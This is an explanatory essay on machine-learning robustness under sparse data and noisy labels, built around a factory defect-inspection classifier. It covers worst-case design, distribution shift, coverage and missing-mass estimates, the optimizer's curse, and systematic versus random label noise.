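# Robustness under sparse data and noise: why it takes priority and what it costs

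## What does robustness mean, and against what?

Robustness is a system's ability to perform acceptably when conditions differ, within stated limits, from those its designers assumed. Peter Huber and other statisticians began formal work on robustness in the 1960s, looking for estimates that a few wildly wrong measurements could not ruin. Control engineers followed in the late 1970s, because real machines behave differently from the equations used to design them. Robust optimisation, the study of decisions that stay acceptable when their inputs are uncertain, matured in the 1990s. Machine learning drew on this work, and it also needs robustness because a model learns its behaviour from examples, which rarely match every situation in which people will use it.

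Robustness has several meanings. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards institute's risk framework, adopts an international definition, by which a robust system can maintain its level of performance "under a variety of circumstances". NIST extends this to unanticipated uses, which is a reasonable aim but gives a designer nothing to test against. Creager (2023), in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, lists narrower senses: resistance to tiny malicious changes in an image, estimates that hold up despite outliers, decisions that tolerate measurement error, and low expected loss across a family of related distributions. All of these presuppose a list of what may go wrong, without which a claim of robustness is hard to assess.

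### An inspection line

Suppose a factory casts metal housings for pumps. A camera photographs each housing, and a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) marks it good or defective. The factory trained the classifier on 300 images labeled by its own inspectors, and 40 of those images show defective housings. On the production line, dust settles on the lens, and on sunny afternoons glare from a window falls across one side of the housing. The inspectors also all mistake hairline cracks beside the bolt holes for harmless tool marks, so they label those housings good.

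Real factories face the same shortage of examples. Inspection models traditionally needed thousands of images, according to *Beyond CLIP* (2026). Newer models such as CLIP, which is pretrained on a vast collection of captioned images, can reduce this to 50–100 per class, but even 50 defective images can be hard to collect when a process rarely fails or runs in small volumes. In *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing*, Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues (2026) had 50 real images of printing defects on electric shavers, 30 of one kind and 10 each of two others, from which to generate synthetic ones. They tested their classifiers on 24 real images. One extra mistake on a test set that small lowers measured accuracy by about four percentage points, so scarcity also limits how well a manufacturer can evaluate a model.

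### The worst case, worked once

The standard formulation uses x for the design, meaning everything the factory can choose about its classifier, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) for the conditions the classifier meets. The resulting cost is h(x, ξ). In inspection, this cost should weigh false rejects, which waste good housings, differently from false accepts, which let defective ones through.

The designers have a best guess about conditions, written ξ̂: a clean lens and even light. The nominal design is the x that minimises h(x, ξ̂). A robust designer first lists the conditions that the system must tolerate, the uncertainty set Ξ, and then chooses the x whose highest cost anywhere in that set is lowest:

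min over x of [ max over ξ in Ξ of h(x, ξ) ]

Suppose the factory has two candidate designs. Design A relies on fine detail in sharp images, while Design B relies on coarser features that remain visible through a dirty lens. The costs below are invented and are in euros per 100 housings.

| | Clean lens | Dust | Glare | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 2 | 9 | 14 | 14 |
| Design B | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

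A designer who assumes a clean lens picks A, because it costs 2 euros and B costs 4. Guarding against all three conditions means comparing worst-case costs, which are 14 euros for A and 6 for B, so the designer picks B instead. With B, the factory pays 2 euros more than it would with A when the lens is clean and 8 euros less under glare.

The worst-case rule ignores how often each condition occurs. If the factory's bad days divide evenly between dust and glare, A has the lower average cost whenever more than three quarters of all days are clean. Distributionally robust optimisation softens the rule by taking the worst case over the possible frequencies of the conditions rather than over the conditions themselves. If the factory knows only that between 60% and 90% of days are clean, the least favourable mix is 60% clean days. At that mix, A costs 5.8 on average and B costs 4.6, so B is again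 the better choice, though by a much smaller margin than in the table.

A robust choice protects only against the conditions in the set. If dust and glare were removed from the list, the robust choice would be A. Vibration that blurs the image has no column in the table, so the choice doesn't account for it. In *Robust Processing and Learning*, an overview of robust methods written around wireless systems, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) name the choice of set as a main unsolved difficulty. A set that is too large makes the design overly conservative, and one that is too small gives little protection.

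Their formal definition has two parts. First, a change of size ε in the conditions may change the cost by at most l times ε, so a smaller l means a more robust design. Second, the cost must stay below a tolerance t for all conditions in the set. If t is 8 euros, Design B meets the second requirement but Design A does not. Insensitivity alone does not make a design good, since a classifier that rejects every housing performs identically in dust and in clean air. Wang and colleagues therefore also compare a design's cost with the lowest cost anyone could have achieved by knowing the true conditions.

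Nobody knows them, so in practice designers draw the set around their guess. Because distance is symmetric, a set of radius ε around the guess contains the truth whenever the guess lies within ε of the truth. Designers still have to choose ε without knowing how wrong the guess is.

### Gaps, noise and shift

The factory's troubles damage the classifier in different ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

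Suppose the foundry replaces a worn mould and the new one leaves shallow pits that none of the 300 images shows. Even if every existing image and label were perfect, the classifier would have no basis for judging a pitted housing. This is a coverage gap, a kind of input that occurs in use but is absent, or nearly absent, from the training data. Sapoutzoglou and colleagues warn that a model with few training samples may confidently assign a familiar label to such a defect. A large dataset can have the same problem. *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing* (2025) offers over 15,000 images, but they come from only 46 physical parts in two gearboxes, and performance can vary strongly depending on which parts are held back for testing.

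An inspector who occasionally presses the wrong key produces random noise. These slips are independent of one another, and their effects tend to cancel as data accumulate. The rule about hairline cracks produces systematic noise, because every inspector errs in the same direction on the same kind of housing, and another thousand images would carry the same mistake. Wang and colleagues express the difference as a bound on the error of an estimate. The part of the error due to finite sample size can vanish as the sample grows, but the part due to sampling from a corrupted source can remain, however large the sample. The factory may not notice the systematic errors, since a test set labelled by the same inspectors would count the classifier's missed cracks as correct.

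Slips of the key and the crack rule are both label noise, wrong answers attached to training examples. Input noise corrupts what the camera records, and it too can be random (specks of dust that land anywhere on the lens) or systematic (glare that always falls on the same side). Label noise does its harm through training and testing, but input noise can also do harm in use, where there is no averaging to reduce its effect, so one badly smeared photograph can be enough to let a cracked housing through. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) notes that damaged sensors can pixelate or blur an image as well as speckle it.

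Distribution shift is the broader term for any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data met in use. It comes in several forms:

- Glare that was absent from the training images changes the inputs but leaves the correct verdict on each housing as it was (covariate shift).
- A worn tool that doubles the share of defective housings changes how often each verdict is correct (label shift, which is a different matter from label noise).
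- A customer who tightens the specification changes the correct verdict itself (concept shift), and some of the old labels become wrong overnight.

A coverage gap is the extreme case, in which the training data contain almost no examples of the kind of input the model now receives. The *ICME 2026 Grand Challenge on Cross-Scenario Defect Detection and Fine-Grained Severity Grading* (2026) is a competition built around shift. It supplied 1,492 training images of semiconductor wafers and 2,323 test images with more varied lighting, wafer texture and defect scale. Its premise is that inspection models often fail badly when the imaging device or the illumination is new. If so, a good score on test images from the original set-up is weak evidence of robustness. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) makes the same point about accuracy on standard benchmarks.

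The changes described so far happen by chance. But a supplier whose pay depends on the number of housings accepted might look for a smear of grease that makes the classifier pass a crack. Researchers call resistance to such deliberate changes adversarial robustness, and *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) separates it from robustness to sensor noise, lighting, weather and gradual drift. NIST discusses attacks under security. The maximum in the formula above describes what the system faces when an attacker searches for the worst case, but it is only a precaution against chance changes such as dust.

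Defences against one kind of change do not reliably protect against others either. Adversarial training fits a model on the worst allowed alteration of each training example, and in images the allowed alterations are usually too small for a person to notice. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that this framework cannot capture a wide range of natural changes, such as lighting, weather or camera defects, so a classifier trained this way could still fail in bright sunlight.

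### Tolerating uncertainty or reducing it

A designer can also deal with uncertainty by gathering information, and Wang and colleagues build their account on the contrast between this adaptive approach and robustness. An adaptive system updates its estimate of the conditions and changes its behaviour to suit, while a robust system keeps one fixed design and tolerates any conditions within the set. In their example of driving in fog, the adaptive strategy is to gauge the visibility and adjust the fog lights, and the robust one is to drive slowly however thick the fog is. On the inspection line, Design B is robust if left alone, whereas adding a sensor that detects dust and triggers a cleaning, or retraining each week on freshly labelled images, would be adaptive.

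Adaptation is attractive because a factory that always knew the state of its camera could run A in clean conditions and B otherwise, paying 2, 5 and 6, which no single design in the table can match. If the sensor mistook glare for a clean lens, though, the factory would pay 14. Wang and colleagues accept that adaptive methods generally do better when more information is available, and they count the lost opportunity to adapt among the disadvantages of robust design. Their central claim is that robustness is indispensable when a designer can get neither updated knowledge of the uncertainties nor extra resources to reduce them.

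The case for putting robustness ahead of peak performance rests on that claim. Part of the claim is nearly true by definition, since a system without new information cannot adapt and its designers must therefore choose one fixed design. But that design need not be B. If nine days in ten are clean and a failure is no worse than the table shows, A does better on average. The argument also requires that bad conditions be common enough or their consequences serious enough, which is more likely for a pump in a hospital ventilator than for a smudge on a shaver.

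A second difficulty is that robust design also requires information, because someone has to specify the uncertainty set. A factory that has 300 images and cannot get more will struggle to judge how far its conditions may vary, so robustness is hardest to specify in the same circumstances where Wang and colleagues call it indispensable. They argue from definitions and mathematics, with worked applications in wireless sensing and communication, and leave open how well anyone can specify the set from sparse data.

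It is also unclear how often new information is unavailable. *Beyond CLIP* examines models that work from as few as two reference images per class, which most factories could supply after a change of mould. Sapoutzoglou and colleagues propose a classifier that passes ambiguous units to a human reviewer and so obtains new information one unit at a time, but they have not yet evaluated the whole pipeline in operation. If methods like these prove reliable, fewer systems will have to rely on tolerance alone.

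Robustness competes with optimality, computational efficiency and soundness. Optimality is the best attainable performance under the assumed conditions, and Design B performs below that level on every clean day. Computational efficiency suffers because accounting for the worst case adds work that a nominal design avoids. A verification method is sound if whatever it declares safe is in fact safe under its stated assumptions, and a designer who insists on soundness may have to accept a simpler model or a smaller uncertainty set. A draft standard from ISO/IEC, the international standards bodies, says that formal methods can demonstrate stable performance under "locally varying conditions", which is a much narrower claim than good behaviour on a dusty factory floor.

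## Why do gaps in the training data make robustness matter more?

Scarce data strengthen the case for robustness in two ways. A small dataset leaves out many of the inputs a system will receive, so its designers can't know how it will behave on them. And a design that scored best on a small dataset probably did so partly by luck, so it will tend to do worse in use than its designers expect. But neither point shows by itself that a robust design is the better choice.

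### How much a dataset can cover

Suppose six factors determine how a photograph of a pump housing looks: dirt on the lens, brightness, the angle of the light, the position of the housing, the finish of the metal and the kind of defect (including "none"). If d factors have 10 levels each, there are 10^d combinations, so six factors give a million. A dataset of 10,000 images can contain at most 1% of them, and the factory's 300 images at most 0.03%.

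But few systems need every combination. Software testers have found that interactions among a small number of components cause nearly all failures, so they check combinations of only t factors at a time. For t = 2, six factors form 15 pairs, each with 100 combinations of levels, for a total of 1,500. Every image contains 15 of these, so 300 well-chosen images could cover all 1,500. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to training data, defining combinatorial coverage as the share of all valid t-way combinations that appear in a dataset. The factory's images could therefore have 100% coverage for t = 2 and 0.03% for t = 6. The relevant figure depends on how many factors have to interact before the classifier fails, which designers rarely know in advance.

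### The chance that the next case is new

Counting combinations gives each one equal weight, although many may never occur on a production line. A more useful measure is the probability that the next input will be of an unseen type, which statisticians call the missing mass. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces work on it back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of cases. If the factory has logged 1,000 housings and 80 types appear only once, the chance that the next housing is of an unseen type is about 80/1,000, or 8%.

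To check the reasoning, we can remove each housing from the log in turn and see whether the other 999 include one of its type. They do in all but the 80 one-off cases, so 8% of the logged housings would have been new to a log of the rest. The estimate doesn't depend on the total number of types in existence, but it does depend on how finely the factory divides them. If the factory treats every scratch pattern as a separate type, nearly every housing is a one-off and the estimate approaches 100%.

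For a log of this size, the estimate is fairly accurate. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case squared error between 0.608/n and 0.618/n, so with 1,000 cases the typical error is at most about 2.5 percentage points. An error that size would be far too large for a factory trying to avoid a one-in-a-million defect. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) adds that no estimator of the missing mass has a reliably small relative error for every possible distribution.

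A related formula, which *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) attributes to Good and Toulmin, predicts how many new types further cases will reveal. For a second batch of 1,000 housings, it takes the number of types seen once, subtracts the number seen twice, adds the number seen three times, and so on. If 30 types appeared twice and 15 three times, and the later terms roughly cancel, the second batch would reveal about 65 new types, but doubling the log would still leave some types unseen.

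All of this holds only if future cases come from the same source as the logged ones. Suppose that next month 5% of housings come from a new mould, all of types missing from the log. Each of the other 95% still has an 8% chance of being a missing type, so the true figure is 0.95 × 8% + 5%, or 12.6%. The estimate from the log would still be 8%, because the log predates the mould. A shift towards familiar types would make the estimate too high instead, but new suppliers, tools and seasons mostly add types.

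### What robustness buys when data are thin

An 8% chance of meeting a new type is smaller than it sounds if the classifier judges most new types correctly. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, worked out one condition under which a model's performance on its training examples carries over to new ones. They divide the space of possible examples into K cells. A learning method is robust in their sense if the model's loss (its penalty for error) differs by at most ε between a training example and any new example in the same cell. Assume that no loss exceeds M and that the n training examples are independent draws from the source of future cases. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

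|expected loss − training loss| ≤ ε + M √[ (2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n ]

The first term allows for differences within a cell. The second allows for the sample's having too many examples from some cells and too few from others, and it charges up to M for each unit of mismatch. With M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the second term comes to:

| Cells | 10,000 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
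| 10,000 | 1.18 | 6.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 11.8 | 68 |

The loss can never exceed 1, so a bound above 1 is uninformative. The bound exceeds 1 once the number of cells passes about 72% of the number of examples. If every combination of the six factors is its own cell, 10,000 images are far too few for an informative bound.

Robustness helps because it allows larger cells. Splitting each factor into two levels instead of ten leaves 64 cells. If a model's loss varies by at most 0.05 inside each one, then with 10,000 examples its expected loss is within about 0.15 of its training loss. A model that reacts sharply to a little more dust might vary by 0.6 inside the same cells, which raises the bound to 0.70. Smaller cells would reduce that variation but require far more data. This is the clearest mathematical reason to value robustness more when examples are few.

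The bound is only an upper limit, so a large value doesn't prove that the error is large. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) notes that a model can generalise well even if the algorithm that produced it is not robust. Xu and Mannor prove that a weaker form of robustness is both necessary and sufficient for generalisation, but their result holds as the number of examples grows without limit, so it is little help with 300. The bound also limits only the gap between the loss in training and the loss in use, not the loss itself.

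### Which gaps do harm

The main objection to counting cells is that natural inputs cluster. Most combinations of dirt, light and finish may never occur, and a trained model can often interpolate between the examples it has seen, so an empty cell doesn't necessarily lead to a failure.

*Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, 2022) gives this objection some support. Its improved bound depends mainly on the number of cells the training data occupy, and only logarithmically on the total number of cells. In tests on standard image datasets, about 60,000 training images sorted into 100 cells occupied fewer than 30 of them. If the 10,000 images in the million-cell example occupied only 20 cells, the sampling term would fall from 11.8 to about 0.52.

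The factory gains much less from this. With a million cells and 300 images, even the improved bound is uninformative once the images occupy two or more cells. Kawaguchi and colleagues also prove a sharper version of the bound, which includes the highest average loss in any unoccupied cell. So clustering can mean that inputs rarely land in empty cells when the model is in use, but it doesn't guarantee how the model will behave when one does.

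Cody and colleagues directly tested the connection between coverage and error. They trained a classifier on 9,000 upright images of handwritten digits, then tested it on 10,000 images rotated by each of several angles. They described every image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dense the ink is, and where the image falls in the compressed representation of an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them). They counted an image as uncovered if any two of its factor levels never appeared together in the upright images.

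| Rotation | Uncovered images | Accuracy on covered | Accuracy on uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 161 | 96% | 81% |
| 45° | 1,683 | 49% | 18% |
| 90° | 3,152 | 21% | 9% |

These results count against earlier critics' claim that coverage does not correlate with error on natural inputs. They also show that the classifier does not necessarily fail on uncovered images, since at 15° it still got four out of five of them right.

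But the table supports coverage less strongly than Cody and colleagues suggest. At 45° overall accuracy was 44%, and it would have risen only to 49% if the classifier had done as well on the uncovered images as on the covered ones. Most of the drop in accuracy came from images that the measure counted as covered. The result also depended on the choice of factors. The correlation disappeared when the researchers left out the autoencoder factor, because loops and ink density hardly change when a digit is rotated. One set of handwritten digits is also weak evidence about machine inspection.

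The experiment suggests that a gap matters if it changes the features the classifier relies on, and that it matters more the further the new inputs are from anything in the training data. Accuracy fell from 95% at 15° to 17% at 90°. On the inspection line, an amount of dust midway between two amounts in the training images is probably harmless. The shallow pits left by the new mould are more dangerous because the training images contain no similar examples.

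This limits the coverage argument. A designer who knows that dust is under-represented can include heavy dust in the uncertainty set and choose a design that tolerates it, but can't do the same for pits they haven't thought of. Gaps strengthen the case for robustness most clearly when the designer can name what is missing but can't collect examples of it.

### Why the best-looking design disappoints

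Sparse data also lead designers to overrate the candidate they choose. Suppose the factory builds ten equally good classifiers, runs 25 trials of each, and picks the one with the highest average. Single outcomes have a standard deviation of 10, so each classifier's average has a standard error of 10/√25, or 2. Luck raises some averages and lowers others, and the highest of the ten exceeds the true value by 1.54 standard errors on average, so the factory overrates its choice by about 3.1. With 2,500 trials of each classifier, the standard error falls to 0.2 and the factory overrates its choice by about 0.31.

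Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. The name comes from a 2006 article, and Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected some of its figures in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that assumes only that the estimates are unbiased. The factory picks the design with the highest score, so the chosen design scores at least as high as the truly best one. On average, the truly best design's score equals its true value, which is at least as high as the chosen design's true value. The chosen design's score is therefore, on average, at least as high as its true value.

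The overrating is worst when all ten options are equally good. If one design is clearly better than the rest, it usually wins on merit, and luck adds less to its score. In Smith and Winkler's corrected figures for three options, the overrating is 0.85 standard errors when the true values are equal, 0.54 when one standard error separates each from the next, and 0.21 when two do. Their original article gave 0.22 and 0.05 for the last two cases, so the curse fades more slowly than it first appeared. Shared errors also reduce the overrating. If the factory tests all ten classifiers on the same few photographs, an easy set raises every score and does less to favour one classifier over another.

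The effect can be large in practice. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, studied 5,610 decisions on transport projects whose costs overran by $2.77 billion in total. They attributed about 24% of the overrun to systematic bias in the estimates and the rest to selecting the alternative with the best estimate. They inferred this split with a statistical model, because nobody learns what the rejected alternatives would have cost.

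Machine learning developers have many chances to make the same mistake, because they routinely try many versions and keep the best. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) examines MIPROv2, a program that tests candidate instructions for a language model and keeps the highest scorer. When the test had only 16 items, between six and nine candidates tied for first place in some runs, and the program kept the first of them. Across four set-ups, the theory predicted that the winner's score would be too high by 9.0, 0.9, 7.7 and 1.9 points, and the observed errors were 5.5, 0.7, 6.6 and 2.4. The predictions were too high in three of the four, but they separated the large effects from the small ones. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, and found that privately testing 20 variants and publishing only the best raised the top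 score by about 50 points.

Researchers overlook the problem too. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, collected 55 papers on data-driven decisions from the journal *Management Science*. All but two estimated a policy's benefit by fitting a model to data and using it to predict what would have happened under the policy, a method that yields over-optimistic results. Gaps in the training data can make this worse, because a search over many designs tends to favour those the model overestimates, and the model's errors are likely to be largest where training examples are fewest.

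### From disappointment to a different choice

So far, the argument gives a factory reason to distrust the winner's score, but not to reject the winner. In the example of ten equal classifiers, the factory loses nothing by its choice, although it has promised too much. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's goal. The inflated score matters a great deal to someone who wants an accurate forecast, but taking the highest score can be close to optimal for someone who only wants to avoid picking a worse option than necessary.

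Sparse data change which classifier is the better choice when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose past experience suggests that classifiers of this kind average 80% accuracy with a standard deviation of 4 points. One candidate scores 90% with a standard error of 4, and another scores 88% with a standard error of 2. Smith and Winkler propose combining each score with the prior expectation, giving noisier scores less weight. This lowers the first candidate's estimate to 85% and the second's to 86.4%, so the second is the better choice despite its lower score.

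Ben-Haim asks where the prior probabilities would come from, which is a fair question when the factory has only 300 images. He proposes instead setting a minimum acceptable result and choosing the candidate whose score could be wrong by the most standard errors and still meet it. If the minimum is 80%, the first candidate has a margin of 2.5 standard errors and the second a margin of 4, so the rule selects the second again. If the minimum is 87%, the margins are 0.75 and 0.5, so the rule selects the first. This rule needs no prior, but the choice depends heavily on the minimum the factory sets.

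Distributionally robust optimisation addresses the optimiser's curse by changing the quantity the designer minimises. In *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions*, Bennouna and Van Parys (2022) require the predicted cost to be, with high probability, at least as high as the true cost for every possible decision at once. The guarantee therefore covers whichever decision the optimiser picks. A prediction of infinite cost would also meet this requirement, so they look for the smallest prediction that does.

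In practice, robust methods give only partial protection. *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity* (2026) tested two of them on a stock-ordering problem and found that actual costs were higher than predicted for both. It notes that this gap is typically smaller for robust models than for classical ones, and the method with the smallest gap needed more computation. Bennouna and Van Parys note that the error from a finite sample shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so more data would also help, though not with systematic noise.

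## Why does collecting more data not cure systematic noise?

Random errors tend to cancel out as a dataset grows, but systematic errors do not. If the errors are biased in one direction, more data only brings the average closer to the wrong answer. A classifier tolerates such errors better than an average does, because it only has to pick the right label, not estimate an exact value. It still fails if most of the labels for one kind of input are wrong.

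### The two parts of an error

Suppose the factory measures n of the bolt holes it drills to estimate their average depth. The readings have standard deviation σ, partly because the holes differ and partly because the gauge is imprecise. The gauge's worn tip also adds the same amount b to every reading.

The average reading misses the true average by b plus the mean of n random errors. Squaring that sum gives b², the square of the mean random error, and twice the product of the two. The product has an expected value of zero, because the random errors are as likely to be too high as too low on average. The expected square of the mean random error is σ²/n. So

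mean squared error = b² + σ²/n

Let σ be 10 micrometres and b be 1. The last column below gives the chance that the true depth lies within two standard errors of the average reading. If the gauge were accurate, that chance would be about 95%.

| Holes measured | Random part, σ²/n | Bias part, b² | Bias as share of error | Interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 | 1 | 20% | 93% |
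| 100 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 84% |
| 2,500 | 0.04 | 1 | 96% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 99% | 0% |

With 25 holes, replacing the worn tip cuts the mean squared error from 5 to 4, while measuring another 75 holes cuts it to 2. With 10,000 holes, doubling the sample cuts the error only from 1.01 to 1.005, while replacing the tip removes nearly all of it. Reducing random error should therefore come first when data are sparse, with bias becoming the priority as the sample grows.

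Whether a dataset counts as sparse depends on the size of the bias. The random and systematic parts of the error are equal when n = σ²/b², which is 100 holes here but only four if the tip adds 5 micrometres. A factory with 300 images therefore can't assume that chance causes most of its error. It also can't find b from its readings alone, because readings that are all 1 micrometre too high look just like accurate readings from slightly deeper holes. To find b, it needs a second gauge or a hole of known depth.

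As the interval column shows, more data also narrows the interval around the biased estimate, so the interval is more likely to exclude the truth. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, sums up this danger as "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves," and points out that small samples are partly protected because their wide intervals have a fair chance of including the truth despite the bias.

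### A small selection bias in a huge sample

The 10,000 biased readings are about as accurate as 99 readings from a perfect gauge, and no number of biased readings could match more than 100. Meng works out the same kind of effective sample size for data that are individually correct but unrepresentative. If a dataset records a fraction f of a population, the error of its average is exactly

error = ρ × √[(1 − f)/f] × σ

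Here σ is the standard deviation of the quantity across the population, and ρ is the correlation between an individual's value and whether the dataset includes that individual. Random sampling keeps ρ extremely close to zero in a large population, but nothing keeps it there when people decide for themselves whether to answer. The dataset's effective size, meaning the size of a simple random sample with the same squared error, is about f / [(1 − f)ρ²].

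Meng applied this to the 2016 US presidential election. He guessed that the late polls combined might have reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. From a large election survey, he estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for Trump voters, who were less likely to respond. At that value, the 2.3 million answers are worth about 400 from a simple random sample. If ρ were 0.05, answers from half of all eligible voters, about 115 million people, would be worth no more than 400 from such a sample.

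A correlation of 0.005 is large enough to do this. When a sample covers only 1% of the population, it corresponds to response rates of roughly 0.95% among Trump voters and 1.05% among everyone else. In a tied race, the combined polls would show Trump at 47.5%, a significant error of 2.5 points. If the bias were ten times smaller, the effective sample size would rise to 40,000, still a loss of more than 98%.

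The survey also let Meng check his theory across the states. If ρ is about the same everywhere, the error measured in standard errors should grow with the square root of the number of voters, which is a slope of 0.5 on a logarithmic scale. He found a slope of 0.44 (standard error 0.09) for Trump's vote share and 0.15 (standard error 0.16) for Clinton's, where there was little sign of selective response. He could run this check only because the election later revealed the true vote shares. The sample alone gives no direct information about ρ, because everyone in it responded.

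The same thing could happen to a factory's records. Suppose the factory makes a million housings a year, of which 4% are defective, and its archive has records for 62% of the defective housings and 49.5% of the good ones. The archive then holds half a million records, and almost 5% of them are for defective housings. A random sample of about 400 housings would typically give an equally accurate estimate of the defect rate.

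More data can cure this bias if the factory records nearly everything, since (1 − f)/f falls to zero as f approaches 1. Meng therefore judges that an administrative dataset covering 80% of a population may well be more trustworthy than a 1% survey with a 60% response rate. But his formula assumes that the recorded values are correct, and an archive of every housing would still contain the inspectors' mistakes about hairline cracks.

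### When wrong labels cancel

A classifier can learn from labels that are mostly wrong if the errors are spread evenly. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) consider K classes and replace each correct label, with probability α, by one of the K − 1 wrong labels chosen at random. They prove that these errors are harmless as the amount of data approaches infinity, as long as α is below (K − 1)/K, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten.

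The proof relies on the order of the class probabilities, which uniform noise preserves. The noise multiplies every class's probability by the same positive factor and adds the same constant to each, so the most likely class stays the most likely. Suppose a smudged digit is a 3 with probability 70% and an 8 with probability 30%. If 80% of labels are wrong, 3 is still the most common label for such digits, at about 16.7%, compared with 12.2% for 8 and 8.9% for each of the other digits.

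Uniform noise has shrunk the correct label's lead from 40 percentage points to 4.4, so detecting it with the same confidence takes roughly 28 times as many labels. In effect, the noise makes an adequate dataset sparse. The theorem assumes a classifier whose estimates of the label frequencies become exact as data accumulate, so it does not predict how a factory would fare with 300 images.

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) measured how much label noise networks tolerate in practice. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images, added a growing number of randomly labelled ones, and tested the trained networks on clean images.

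| Dataset | Random labels per correct label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | over 90% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 10 | over 85% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 5 | over 70% (right class among top five guesses) |

Some of the random labels were correct by chance, so about 89% of the MNIST labels were wrong, just under the theoretical limit of 90%.

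In experiments by Rolnick and colleagues, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST when ten random labels accompanied each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. The full training set grew from about 22,000 examples to about 510,000. They found that the number of correct labels required rose slightly faster than in proportion to the noise.

They also tested structured noise on MNIST, in which some wrong labels are more common than others. They added 20 noisy labels per correct one and favoured the digits that networks most often confuse with the true digit, those least often confused with it, or digits in a random order. They varied this preference from none up to the point where the most common wrong label was as frequent as the correct one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the preference was near that maximum. The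 correct label must therefore remain the most likely one, if only by a small margin.

Even so, mislabelling one class more often than the other can do lasting harm where the right answer is uncertain. For two classes, Priebe and colleagues quote a formula in which the long-run error is the lowest achievable rate multiplied by 1 + 2|α − β| / [1 − 2 max(α, β)], where α and β are the labelling error rates for the two classes. If inspectors mislabel 10% of good housings and 30% of defective ones, the multiplier is 2. This does no harm when the images leave no doubt about the verdict, because the lowest achievable rate is then zero. But if the best possible classifier makes errors on 3% of housings, the factory could end up with a 6% error rate, however many labels it collects.

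### When the wrong label has the majority

In all of Rolnick and colleagues' experiments on mislabelled images, the chance of a wrong label depended at most on the image's true class, so a badly written 3 was no more likely to be mislabelled than a clear one. But people's labelling errors tend to cluster on particular inputs, so the overall error rate can be low even when most labels for one kind of input are wrong.

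Suppose one housing in 60 has a hairline crack beside a bolt hole. Inspectors recognise the crack in 30% of these housings, slightly more than in the earlier example, and label the other 70% good. If every other label is correct, only 1.2% of all labels are wrong, far below the 50% limit for two classes. Suppose also that the classifier learns, for each kind of housing, whichever label is more common in training.

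With 300 images, about five show such a crack, and there is a 16% chance that most of the five have the correct label. With 1,500 images and 25 cracks, the chance falls to 1.7%. With 6,000 images, it is below one in 10,000. A small dataset can therefore give the right answer by luck, and adding images makes that less likely.

On a test set labelled by the same inspectors, a classifier that passes every one of these cracked housings would match the labels 99.5% of the time, while a perfect classifier would match only 98.8%. A factory that chose by test score would therefore reject the perfect classifier, and a larger test set would make that mistake more certain.

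Real classifiers don't treat each kind of housing separately, and this sometimes helps. A simple model that cannot distinguish a crack beside a bolt hole from a crack elsewhere might reject both and be right by accident. More data would let a flexible model learn the inspectors' exception.

Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, tested the effect of clustered label errors on artificial two-dimensional data with 100 training examples per class. When errors depended only on the true class, the network tolerated them up to a tipping point, which was as low as 50% if all the errors for a class went to a single wrong label. When errors were concentrated on particular inputs, accuracy could fall significantly with only 10% or 20% of labels wrong. The most damaging errors were on clear-cut examples far from the true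 boundary between classes, because they created a false boundary there. These data are very different from photographs of castings, but the mechanism is the same as in the crack example.

There is also a classifier's version of b² + σ²/n. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, compare how strongly the noisy labels and the true ones favour the correct class for each input. Let ε be the largest share of inputs on which the noisy labels give too weak a signal, including those on which they favour the wrong class. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the error of any method trained only on noisy labels exceeds the lowest achievable by at least

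[(K − 1)/K] ε + a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n

For the cracks, K is 2 and ε is 1/60, so the excess error that never shrinks is about 0.8% of housings. Under some assumptions about the classifier, ordinary training that ignores the noise comes close to this limit, with a permanent excess error of at most ε, or 1.7%. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) gives a similar lower bound, proportional to the noise level.

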